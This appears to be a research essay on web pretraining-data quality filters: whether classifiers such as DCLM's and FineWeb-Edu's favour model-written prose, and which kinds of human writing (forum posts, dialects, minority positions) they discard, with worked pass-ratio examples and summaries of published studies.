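If a reference-set classifier's scores depend on the contrast between the reference set and a web sample, its treatment of chatbot prose depends on how common such prose is in each. For example, suppose a hypothetical phrase appears in 10% of model-written texts and 1% of human ones. The last column below shows the phrase's frequency in the reference set divided by its frequency in the web sample. If this ratio is above 1, the phrase raises a page's score.

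| Reference set | Web sample | Frequency in each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 1% and 1% | 1 |
| Half model-written | All human | 5.5% and 1% | 5.5 |
| Half model-written | One-third model-written | 5.5% and 4% | 1.4 |
| All human | One-third model-written | 1% and 4% | 0.25 |

DCLM's classifier corresponds to the second row. Its web examples came from crawls that end in 2022. Li, Fang and colleagues excluded later crawls to keep model-written text out of the corpus, so DCLM contains very little of it, regardless of how the classifier scores such text. Those scores matter more when others apply the same classifier to newer crawls. Nemotron-CC, for example, includes snapshots up to mid-2024.

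Developers could lower the ratio by retraining the classifier on a recent web sample. If the reference set were entirely human-written, the phrase would count against a page. But the distinction is less clear in real prose, because Wikipedia and edited books also contain complete sentences, an even tone and careful explanations. A human reference set could therefore still favor polished chatbot articles over most of the web. Newer language models may also write differently from those that produced OpenHermes.

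Rating classifiers lack this contrast. The annotator model rates each page according to the prompt, so a fluent explanation of boiler pressure gets the same rating no matter how many similar pages are on the web. FineWeb-Edu uses a fixed threshold, so new chatbot articles that pass are added to the corpus without displacing other pages. DCLM keeps the top 10% of pages, so a large number of new high-scoring articles raises the cutoff and displaces human-written pages that would have passed before.

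These mechanisms suggest that polished prose has a pass ratio above 1, but they don't establish it. Style alone can raise scores, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found, but a classifier's preference for certain subjects could offset this. None of the teams that built these classifiers reported separate pass rates for human and model-written pages. To measure how much of any preference comes from the model-written examples, one could train DCLM's classifier once with OpenHermes and once with human answers to the same instructions, then run both versions on a recent crawl.

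## Whether quality classifiers score model-written prose higher

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had the language model Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, and three quality classifiers gave the rewrites higher average scores than the originals. The prompt told the model to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. The classifiers were FineWeb-Edu's and the two rating classifiers from Nemotron-CC.

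| Ratings the classifier imitates | Mean score, originals | Mean score, rewrites | Pages that went from rejected to kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mistral model (Nemotron-CC) | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA model (Nemotron-CC) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a threshold of 3. The 6% for FineWeb-Edu is from the paper's main text; the abstract gives about 7%. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose the least, but FineWeb-Edu let in more new pages than the classifier with NVIDIA's ratings because only pages that cross the threshold count. Even with a threshold of 4, rewriting got about 1% of pages through.

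Rewriting one of the pages, a customer's review of a chocolate tea, raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu rounds to 3. The rewrite changed "I" to "a user" and added a heading, but no information. The score for a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code already scored 4.17, and its score fell to 4.15.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 20,000 FineWeb pages from each of 26 subject areas and scored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier before and after rewriting. The average score rose in all 26. In books and literature, a rewrite at the 25th percentile scored nearly as high as the median original.

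However, the three classifiers' results are not independent, because they share the same embedding model. That model reads at most 512 tokens, so only the opening of a long page affects its score. The experiment did not include a word-based classifier like DCLM's.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the problem came from the classifiers themselves or from the ratings used to train them. They had master's students rate 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, with three students per document. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, which is closely related to FineWeb-Edu's annotator model. This suggests that the classifiers' high scores come partly from the annotator's ratings.

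The 0.77 is not an estimate for ordinary web pages, because the team drew the documents from those whose scores had changed most with rewriting and spread them evenly across the rating scale. Most web pages get low ratings, so an even spread contains unusually many highly rated ones, and some of those owe their rating to chance. A second group of raters would score them lower even if Llama had no bias. The gap also doesn't show that Llama prefers model-written prose. If Llama overrated every page by 0.77 points, more pages would pass, but rewriting would not help them. A preference would produce a larger gap for rewrites than for originals, and the paper reports only the overall average.

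### An illustrative pass ratio

Penedo and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 8% of FineWeb, or 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. If it also keeps 8 of every 100 original pages in the rewriting experiment, and rewriting makes 6 more pass without making any of those 8 fail, then it keeps 14 of every 100 rewrites. The pass ratio is then 14/8, or 1.75, which would raise a model-written share from 33% to 46%.

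Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not report how many pages went from kept to rejected. The table shows how the ratio depends on that number.

| Share of the 8 kept originals that rewriting pushes out | Rewrites kept per 100 | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1.75 |
| One quarter | 12 | 1.5 |
| Half | 10 | 1.25 |
| Three quarters | 8 | 1.0 |

Average scores rose in every subject area, so a loss of three quarters is unlikely, and the ratio for these rewrites is almost certainly above 1. It could also be higher than 1.75, because the 8% is a share of tokens, and the share of pages is smaller if the kept pages are longer than average. If only 5 in 100 originals passed, 6 additional pages would give a ratio of 2.2.

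The calculation also assumes that people wrote all the originals, which is nearly true of FineWeb because most of its snapshots predate ChatGPT. Its assumption that model-written pages on the web resemble these rewrites is much less safe. The resemblance is closest for edited pages such as the nurse's post, although she probably wouldn't ask a model for an encyclopedia article. A fully generated page has no human original, so the model chose the content as well as the wording.

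### Separating style from authorship

Rewriting put the text in a model's words and also made its style encyclopedic, and either change could have raised the scores. If the encyclopedic style raised them, human writing in that style would benefit as much as a model's, and a chatty sales page written by a chatbot would not benefit. If the classifiers respond to features of most model-written prose, such as tidy transitions and uniform sentences, the sales page would score higher too.

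Separating the effect of style from the effect of model authorship would require four versions of each page, with a person and a model each writing one in an encyclopedic style and one in a casual style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested one style and had no human rewriters. They also could not keep the content exactly the same. In the binary-code lesson, Qwen added a closing sentence recommending the material to educators, which the prompt had forbidden. That page's score did not rise, but such a sentence could by itself raise the educational-value score of other pages.

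Self-preference is easier to rule out as an explanation. Studies have found that some language models favor their own output when used as judges, but here Qwen did the rewriting and Llama, Mistral and NVIDIA models supplied the ratings, so no model rated its own prose. The models may still write in similar styles, since they trained on similar text.

*It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by models, and compares it with real encyclopedia articles. Models generated SYNTH's questions, answers and reasoning from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 100 documents from each of three collections.

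| Collection | Mean score |
|---|---|
| SYNTH | 2.23 |
| Wikipedia | 1.64 |
| FineWeb | 1.21 |

Ordinary web pages scored 1.49 after rewriting, even though they included tea reviews and haiku, and the real Wikipedia articles scored only slightly higher. SYNTH, which draws its facts from Wikipedia, scored 0.59 points higher than the Wikipedia articles, about twice the gain from rewriting. An encyclopedic style therefore can't be the only thing that raises scores.

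But something other than authorship could explain the difference. SYNTH consists largely of questions with worked answers, a format close to the teaching material that scores highly under the rating prompt. Most of its source articles also come from Wikipedia's list of "vital" subjects, which is closer to a school curriculum than a random article about a village or a footballer. The samples are small, although a gap of 0.59 is too large to attribute to chance if individual scores typically vary by about a point.

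Format has an even stronger effect on DCLM's classifier. *Gaperon* mixed 35 documents made from benchmark questions into 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked them all with several classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the benchmark documents so high that keeping only the top 5% of the mix would make them about 20 times as common. *Gaperon*'s own classifier gave them no significant boost.

The classifier's positive examples are also questions and answers, so the same preference could benefit pages in that form, such as a list of frequently asked questions about boilers, whether a model or a person wrote them. The benchmark test doesn't show whether the classifier would rank a model-written list above a human-written one.

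### Language models as reviewers

Rating classifiers imitate a language model's judgments, so studies of how language models grade text in other settings are relevant. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated peer review at a machine-learning conference. They took 100 real submissions and had two DeepSeek models produce papers on the same keywords. One model wrote the text, and the other supplied the ideas and also reviewed all the papers.

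The reviewer preferred the model-written paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%, with the rest tied. It accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones, a pass ratio of 1.6. The model-written papers contained no real findings, because the writing system predicted results instead of running experiments. Reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemini showed the same preference.

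In the 15 pairs where the model-written paper outscored the human-written one by the most, human annotators chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the model-written one 33% of the time.

The same team had a model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score of a group of papers from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance threshold of 6. This result is better evidence about ordinary chatbot editing than the Wikipedia experiment is, because the polishing did not impose a particular publication's style.

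The reviewers gave human papers lower scores when their abstracts contained more negative keywords, which are common in work on bias, risk and other critical topics. They gave model-written papers higher scores when the abstracts contained more of these words, and those abstracts had a positive tone throughout. The reviewers may have been reacting to tone, but papers on critical topics could also differ from the others in quality.

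The peer-review results apply most directly to the ratings behind FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. A conference reviewer is supposed to judge whether research is sound and new, so favoring polish is a mistake. FineWeb-Edu's prompt asks for clear and consistent writing, so polish should count for more. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because conference papers are all formal and mostly competent, while web pages range from keyword lists to textbook chapters. A small bonus for style would change which pages are kept only near the threshold. The small classifier trained on the ratings also reproduces them imperfectly and could weaken or exaggerate any preference in them.

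For DCLM's classifier, the peer-review results say little, because no language model rated its training pages.

### A judge with no preference

A Gemini model that rated relevance rather than quality did not favor model-written text. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) took 4,000 pairs of search queries and passages from a collection that predates modern chatbots. They gave one Gemini model a plain request to rewrite the passages and had another rate how relevant each version was to its query.

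The judge rated the rewrites slightly lower than the original passages, whereas a general preference for model-written text should have raised the ratings. The team then replaced the passages in a ranking of search results with their rewrites and had the judge rescore the ranking. The score fell from 0.883 to 0.868 on one set of queries and rose from 0.818 to 0.825 on the other, but neither change was statistically significant. The judge showed no general preference for model-written text even though it came from the same model family as the writer.

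The two studies may differ because their judges assessed different things. Whether a passage answers a query depends mainly on its content, which a faithful rewrite preserves. Presentation can have more influence on ratings of educational value or a paper's merit. The results from search thus show that an annotator model doesn't always favor model-written prose, but they are weak evidence about an annotator whose instructions reward good writing. Developers who want to reduce the effect of polished writing on scores might do better to change the rating prompt than the annotator model.

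Balog and colleagues did find a strong bias of another kind, toward search systems that use language models. They compared these systems with a ranking they had built from human judgments of relevance. On the first set of queries, the human-based ranking scored 0.892 and the best model-based system 0.747 when people judged relevance. With Gemini as the judge, the order reversed, and the scores were 0.864 for the human-based ranking and 0.947 for the model-based system. Gemini's relevance judgments evidently matched those of other models, even where people disagreed.

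When a model generates a whole page, it determines the content as well as the wording. An annotator model could score a generated article on boiler pressure higher because the article covers the points that models tend to rate as important. Experiments that rewrite human pages keep the content fixed, so they can't detect this effect.

### How training data reverses a preference

Earlier studies found that the embedding-based systems many search tools use to match queries with passages rank model-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, examined when this preference arises. They mixed human passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2 and scored how highly a system ranked the correct passage of each kind. The human score minus the model-written score, as a percentage of their average,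 is positive when the system prefers human text.

The table shows results for Contriever, one of the systems tested, on a set of scientific claims and a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Contriever's training | Scientific claims | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| General text only, without labeled examples | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Plus MS MARCO, a standard search collection | −25.5% | −22.6% |
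| Plus human passages from the test's own collection | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Plus Llama 2 rewrites of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% |

The same system could rank either human-written or model-written text higher, depending on its training data. Training on model-written passages led systems to rank them higher in seven of eight combinations of system and collection. Training on human text did not reliably have the opposite effect. For example, training Contriever on MS MARCO, a human-written collection, shifted its rankings toward model-written passages.

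Xion and Nejdl also tested whether the systems simply score predictable text higher. For each pair of passages, they checked whether the one more predictable to the system's own encoder got the higher relevance score. It did in about half of the pairs or fewer, which is no more often than chance. The perplexity measurements that apply to perplexity filters therefore can't show which text an embedding-based classifier will score higher.

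Of the studies from other fields, this one uses the method closest to that of quality classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also starts from an embedding model made for search. If the embedding captures differences between human and model-written wording, the formula applied to it can raise or lower the score for those differences, depending on the ratings used to fit it. The result also supports the expectation that a classifier whose positive examples include model-written text will favor similar text. Such text is among the positive examples for DCLM's classifier and for one of the two word-based classifiers used to build the *GneissWeb* corpus (2025).

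The comparison is limited because a search system scores how well a passage fits a query, while a quality classifier scores a page by itself. Word-based classifiers also have no pretrained embedding that could pass on a preference, so they learn only from the differences between their positive and negative examples. Even within one study, it was hard to predict whether model-written or human-written text would be preferred, which is a good reason to measure each classifier separately.

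### Generated pages as they occur on the web

Most of this evidence suggests that model wording raises a page's score, or at least doesn't lower it, but the subjects of model-written pages may lower it. Visokay and colleagues found far more model-written text on .com pages than on .edu or .gov pages, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores school subjects higher than shopping. A tutoring company's generated article on photosynthesis could easily reach the threshold of 3, while the boiler article might score only 2, however well written it is.

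An invented example shows how much subject matter could offset style. Suppose the classifier keeps 2% of human-written commercial pages and 20% of human-written explanatory pages, and that model wording multiplies both rates by 1.75. Suppose also that 80% of model-written pages and 60% of human-written pages are commercial, and the rest are explanatory. He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly model-written sites and 60% of other sites had a clear financial incentive. Under these assumptions, the classifier would keep 9.8% of model-written pages and 9.2% of human-written pages.

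| | Commercial pages kept | Explanatory pages kept | All pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 20% | 9.2% |
| Model-written | 3.5% | 35% | 9.8% |

The pass ratio is 1.75 for each kind of page but 9.8/9.2, or 1.07, for the whole crawl. If 85% of the model-written pages were commercial, the whole-crawl ratio would fall to 0.9, and the filter would slightly lower the model-written share.

The example probably exaggerates the penalty, because a site with a financial incentive can still publish explanatory pages, such as the heating firm's article on how a boiler works. Many companies publish such articles to attract visitors from search engines, and a classifier that scores only the text might treat them as teaching material. The penalty depends on the mix of subjects among model-written pages, and a domain name or business model is only a rough guide to that mix.

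### What later snapshots did to trained models

Hugging Face looked for signs of model-written text in FineWeb because models trained on its newest snapshots had done unusually well. It had trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters, two for each of 96 snapshots, each on 27 billion tokens. The text had passed the basic filters and been deduplicated within its snapshot, but had not been filtered with the educational classifier. Some snapshots produced far worse models than others, and the last few were among those that produced strong models.

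The steep rise in "delve" and six other expressions typical of ChatGPT suggested that those snapshots held more synthetic text. The team concluded that this text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped.

The second possibility has little support. The newest of these snapshots date from early 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that model-written text appeared on only 7% of .com pages and about 2% of .edu pages in February and March of that year. Such a small share is unlikely to account for a clear improvement. The snapshots also differ in other ways. Hugging Face looked at changes in the most common web addresses and at whether benchmark questions had leaked into the crawls, but found no conclusive explanation.

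The experiment bears on how developers choose their classifiers, though it doesn't measure whether classifiers score model-written text higher. Many teams keep the classifier whose selected text trains the best small model. If model-written text does no visible harm at that scale, this test gives them no reason to reject a classifier that lets more of it through. Hugging Face cautioned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

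### Measuring the share before and after a classifier

The most direct test would be to estimate the model-written share of one recent snapshot, run a quality classifier on it, and estimate the share again among the pages the classifier keeps. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that had done this. The SYNTH scores are the nearest substitute, but they compare a purpose-built corpus with ordinary web text and don't measure how classifiers score the generated pages that a crawler finds.

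A random sample of 10,000 English pages would be enough for this test. If FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps 8% of them, about 800 remain, and the sampling error on the model-written share is less than two percentage points. If model-written pages passed the classifier at 1.75 times the rate of other pages, their share would rise from 33% to 46%, an increase much larger than the sampling error.

Detector error is a bigger problem, because filtering may change it. Suppose a detector catches 72% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. In a crawl that is 33% model-written, it flags 27% of pages. Now suppose the classifier has a pass ratio of 1 but keeps the most polished human pages, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of those. The flagged share rises to 34%, although the true share hasn't changed.

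One way to correct for this is to run the same classifier on a crawl from before 2022, then run the detector on the pages the classifier keeps. This would give the detector's false-positive rate for polished human prose, but not the rate at which it misses model-written pages, which could also change with filtering.

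## Which human writing the filters discard

Most filters would discard a town forum post that reads "another bypass nobody asked for, lorries past the school all day, cheers council", because it is too short, has no full stop and teaches nothing. A reply supporting the bypass, "best news in years, get it built", would fail for the same reasons. A planning consultant's twenty-page objection to the bypass would probably pass.

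The resident's post has four properties that are easy to confuse: its topic (a road), its genre (a forum post), its dialect (casual British English, where dialect includes slang and level of formality) and its stance (opposition to the bypass). The usual filters react to topic, genre and dialect, but none of them tests stance. Adding a "not" that reverses an article's position barely changes the score it gets from a word-based classifier like DCLM's.

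A filter can shift the balance of opinion if the two sides write in different ways. Suppose 100 texts oppose a proposed bypass and 100 support it. The opponents wrote 70 comments and 30 articles, while the supporters wrote 30 comments and 70 articles. A filter that keeps 10% of comments and 50% of articles leaves 22 opposing texts and 38 supporting ones. The opponents' share falls from 50% to 37%, although the filter treats both sides alike within each genre. Showing that filters remove dissent therefore requires evidence about how dissenters write as well as what the filters reject.

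### Topic

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. Like the original, it gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They used it to score 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

An analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces estimated how much each feature changed the score when the others stayed the same. The topic effects are relative to a piece about food.

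| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely about Trump and the presidential election | +35 |
| Entirely about sports | +25 |
| Entirely about music | +11 |
| Entirely about Christmas and clothes | −6 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses words such as "I" or "you" | −5 |

The filter scored political opinion very highly, probably because it was trained on so much news. The sites with the most pages in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection were mainstream news outlets such as the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post. A student's column attacking the president would gain far more points for its topic than it would lose for using "I". But on the same topic, a 200-word first-person piece would score about 23 points lower than an 800-word piece without "I" or "you".

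In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied adult writers and tested more filters. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from each one, and paired it with a random page from the same site. They ran ten filters on the random pages: four classifiers with different reference sets, a perplexity filter, Gopher's surface rules and four language identifiers. For most filters, they recorded which pages scored in the top and bottom tenths.

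The topics each classifier scored highly depended on its reference set. Those trained on pages linked from Reddit or cited by Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, while one trained on Wikipedia itself gave high scores to research, film and music. Differences between occupations mostly reflected these topics. The GPT-3-style classifier put 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. Gopher's rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors'. Pages that sell or display things often consist of pictures and product names, with little continuous prose.

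Newer pipelines differ widely in how much they narrow the range of topics. Li and colleagues sorted 50 million documents from each of several corpora into 26 broad subjects and 105 narrower ones, then calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each subject's share of the documents. Raising 2 to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of subjects, which is how many equally common subjects would give the same value.

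| Collection | Effective number of broad subjects | Effective number of narrow subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 21.7 | 60 |
| Nemotron-CC | 20.8 | 71 |
| DCLM | 19.8 | 70 |
| CuraWeb | 19.6 | 67 |
| Dolma 3 | 17.0 | 66 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 45 |

Documents are spread less evenly across broad subjects in every filtered corpus than in the raw crawl, but more evenly across narrow subjects in all except FineWeb-Edu. Filtering may have cut back a few very common kinds of page, which would increase the share of the rest. The top three broad subjects make up 48% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, compared with 26.5% in CuraWeb.

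Law and government is one of CuraWeb's top three subjects. A filter that keeps plenty of text about politics may still discard some kinds of it, such as people's arguments about a planning inquiry, while keeping explanations of how an inquiry works.

### Genre

Counting topics does not reveal a loss of genres. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled web pages by topic and by format, which covers a page's style, purpose and venue, using 24 categories for each. The two labels were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means full independence. Clusters of page embeddings matched the topics (0.46) much more closely than the formats (0.13). Selecting pages from across embedding clusters, as CuraWeb does, therefore protects variety of topic more than variety of genre.

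How many personal blogs are discarded depends heavily on the choice of filter. One of the 50 interest groups in the study by Lucy and colleagues consists of sites whose self-descriptions typically contain the words "blog" and "like".

| Filter | Outcome measured | Blog group | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's surface rules | Removed | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-3-style classifier | In the lowest-scoring tenth | 16% | 10% |
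| Classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | In the lowest-scoring tenth | 16% | 10% |
| Classifier trained on pages Wikipedia cites | In the lowest-scoring tenth | 21% | 10% |
| English identification (fastText) | In the highest-scoring tenth | 22% | 10% |

Surface rules and language identification favoured the blogs, which are mostly ordinary sentences. The classifiers scored them lower because they don't resemble news or reference works. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay for editors, but individuals' pages did better under every filter. Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. The gap is partly due to organisations running most of the shops, but individuals' pages also did better within the same topic under all but one filter. Organisations' pages were shorter, with more symbols and repetition.

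These results make it hard to argue that filters favor institutions over ordinary people in general. But the study did not include the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifiers. Also, people who maintain a website with an "about" page probably write more carefully than people who reply in threads.

Forums do worse in CuraWeb, a newer pipeline. Its surface rules only slightly reduced the share of pages about online communities. In the next stage, a small model trained on GPT-4o's ratings scored each document on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the pipeline discarded any document that scored too low on even one of them. This stage cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. It removed a much larger share than average of the pages about online communities, games, reference material and adult subjects, but almost none of those about religion and clothing.

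Li and colleagues report that most rejected documents failed on format, because of garbled text, broken sentences or clutter, rather than on their facts or the quality of their opinions. This is evidence that a document's stance does not directly affect whether it is rejected. But format checks could still reject forum posts, because people there often write in fragments. The resident's post about the bypass, for example, has no complete sentence. An angry post could also fail on safety, even if its complaint is reasonable.

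Other corpora exclude whole sites, which removes every post on them regardless of topic, dialect or stance. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that covers every page on 5ch.net, a large anonymous forum. The team wanted to avoid harmful text and accepted that the list would also cover many harmless sites. They drew partly on UT1, a set of blocklists that schools use to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which uses UT1 for the OSCAR corpus, UT1's adult list also covers sites with user-generated content, including several social networks.

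Human-written comments can also survive filtering well. For *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), Tripto, Zhang and colleagues collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and had language models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through deduplication, readability checks, a perplexity filter and semantic deduplication. The human comments were among the sets that lost the least. The only model-written set that did as well combined comments from several models, each told to write about a particular aspect of the video. The researchers attribute the high survival rates to variety.

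However, the experiment left out much of what makes comments messy. The team had already removed spam, toxic comments and duplicates, and had collected at most 400 top-ranked comments per video. Joining the comments also kept minimum-length rules from removing them. Most of the surviving documents, both human and model-written, scored near the bottom of the scale for educational value, so a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's would probably discard most of them. Tripto and colleagues conclude that standard filters favor structured, knowledge-rich text and underrepresent social discussion.

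Some kinds of forum are more likely to survive filtering than others. Wettig and colleagues calculated which mix of web text would best prepare a model for MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. That mix contained more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums than the web does, and they found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects for similar kinds of text. A thread in which someone asks why a boiler loses pressure and gets a good explanation may therefore score higher than one in which forty people argue about a bypass.

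### Dialect and background

C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, compiled to keep them out of search suggestions. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this step. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Long comment threads are especially likely to be deleted, since one person's swearing removes the whole page.

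The team sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on a deleted page. In a sample the team read, 22% of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage, and the filter would delete a page on either side of that debate if it contained a listed word.

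Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets and US census data.

| Most likely dialect | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

By these estimates, the blocklist kept African American English at about 0.6 times the rate of White-aligned English. But the blocklist explains little of why the dialect is so rare in C4, where it makes up 0.07% of documents. The removal rate implies that its share was only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. Either the crawl contained few such pages or C4's other rules had already removed them.

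Quality classifiers can also favor writers from some places over others. When Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores for each school newspaper, newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, a newspaper from an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower than one from an entirely urban county. Newspapers scored 1 point higher where the share of college-educated adults was 17 percentage points higher, and also 1 point higher where home values were double. Together, these and the other school characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

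Location also affects language identification. Lucy and colleagues found that one identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages by site owners in Eastern Asia as pages by those in Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a basic test for English. Some pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that caused the software to misidentify their language. The team found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and the scores its pages received.

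A newer audit, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), examined whom the removed text was about. It compared quality classifiers trained on Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages with filters designed to remove harmful text. The classifiers deleted less than 1% of sentences, but both they and the rule-based filters removed more text about women than about any other group in the study. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers discard far more text, so the loss for any group could be much larger.

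### The case for filtering

Most of what these pipelines remove is of little use. For CuraWeb, a list of spam and adult sites removed 2.3 billion documents before the surface rules ran. The rules then removed 4.9 billion more, and 90% of the removals were correct in a sample the team checked with a model and by hand. If that rate holds for the whole stage, the rules wrongly removed about 490 million documents. Developers reasonably accept such losses when the alternative is keeping billions of keyword lists and broken pages.

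Li and colleagues dropped or relaxed eight standard rules, including the minimum length, which they cut from 50 words to 25, and exempted documents on science, mathematics and code from the rules. The looser rules still removed some documents but kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion, while the standard rules would have kept 12.7 billion. Li and colleagues treat the difference as proof that the standard rules discard too much useful text. Some of the extra text was probably junk, since the team's quality model then removed 11 billion documents.

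Filtering also improves benchmark results. Wettig and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens selected in different ways from the same cleaned crawl and averaged each model's accuracy across nine tests.

| How the text was selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 51.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2% |
| DCLM's classifier | 55.1% |
| A better mix of topics and formats, no quality scores | 54.6% |
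| The better mix plus FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 56.2% |

Choosing a better mix of topics and formats gave about the same improvement as a quality classifier. Copying the mix that FineWeb-Edu's classifier produces, without using its scores on individual pages, kept up to 84% of the classifier's improvement. Much of that improvement therefore comes from the topics and formats the classifier favors. Copying the mix from DCLM's classifier worked considerably less well, so that classifier depends more on differences between individual pages.

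These tests mostly consist of questions about facts, science and common sense. Nait Saada and colleagues compared several classifiers' quality tiers with benchmark datasets and found that the two align. A model that had never seen an argument about a road bypass would score no worse on these tests. The scores are good evidence that filtering helps a model answer such questions, but they don't measure how well it can represent what people in a dispute think.

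Exclusion can suit the writer. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would prefer to keep their work out of training data, because of copyright or because nobody asked for their consent.

### Stance

Most of these findings concern subject, genre or manner of writing, as does Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's finding that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia raises its score. The closest measure of political views comes from an additional analysis of the school newspapers, in which Gururangan and colleagues included each county's Republican vote share in the 2016 presidential election. Newspapers from more Republican counties scored significantly lower, and home values and rural location no longer had a significant effect.

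The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the filter penalised conservative opinions. The voters were the students' parents and neighbours, and nobody classified the articles by viewpoint. Republican voting is also closely tied to rural location, so the two effects are hard to separate. The team considered wealth and geography more plausible explanations and left vote share out of its main model. If conservative students write more of the articles in Republican-voting counties, the filter could still reduce the share of conservative views without responding to the views themselves.

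Other evidence suggests that unorthodox claims can pass the filter if they are written in the right style. The same team scored 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Many of the unreliable articles received high scores. A classifier that has learned what news reports look like is unlikely to reject a false or fringe story written as one.

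A direct test of whether the filter prefers a position would compare texts that disagree but match in topic, genre and dialect. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, many of them answering questions on which writers can take either side. The exam question affected the filter's score far more than the examiners' marks did. A question about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are raised the score by 67 percentage points compared with the baseline question, while a high mark added 3. Sorting the answers to one question by the side they take would provide the test, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

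The same test would be more informative for rating classifiers, because the annotator model's ratings can depend on a page's argument as well as its style. FineWeb-Edu's prompt has no criterion for whether a page's opinions are acceptable, but Llama 3 might still rate an essay lower for defending an unpopular view. Comparing its ratings for matched essays on both sides of an issue would reveal such a preference, and running the trained classifier on the same essays would show whether it had learned that preference.

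## Whether the filtered corpus holds a narrower range of positions

The claim that filtering narrows the range of positions in a corpus has three premises: model-written text contains fewer positions than human text, filters keep model-written text more often than human text, and filters discard human pages that take a minority position on a disputed question more often than other human pages.

Suppose 100 pages discuss a planned bypass that most of the town supports. Chatbots wrote 25 of the pages, and 5% of those oppose the bypass. People wrote the other 75, and 30% of those oppose it. The table shows what different filters would do.

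| Filter | Model-written pages left | Human pages left | Share opposing the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 | 23.8% |
| Keeps 15% of model-written and 10% of human pages | 3.75 | 7.5 | 21.7% |
| The same, but keeps only 8% of opposing human pages | 3.75 | 7.05 | 18.4% |
| Keeps 5% of model-written and 10% of human pages | 1.25 | 7.5 | 26.4% |

In the last row, the filter suppresses model-written text, as semantic deduplication might, and the share of opposing pages rises.

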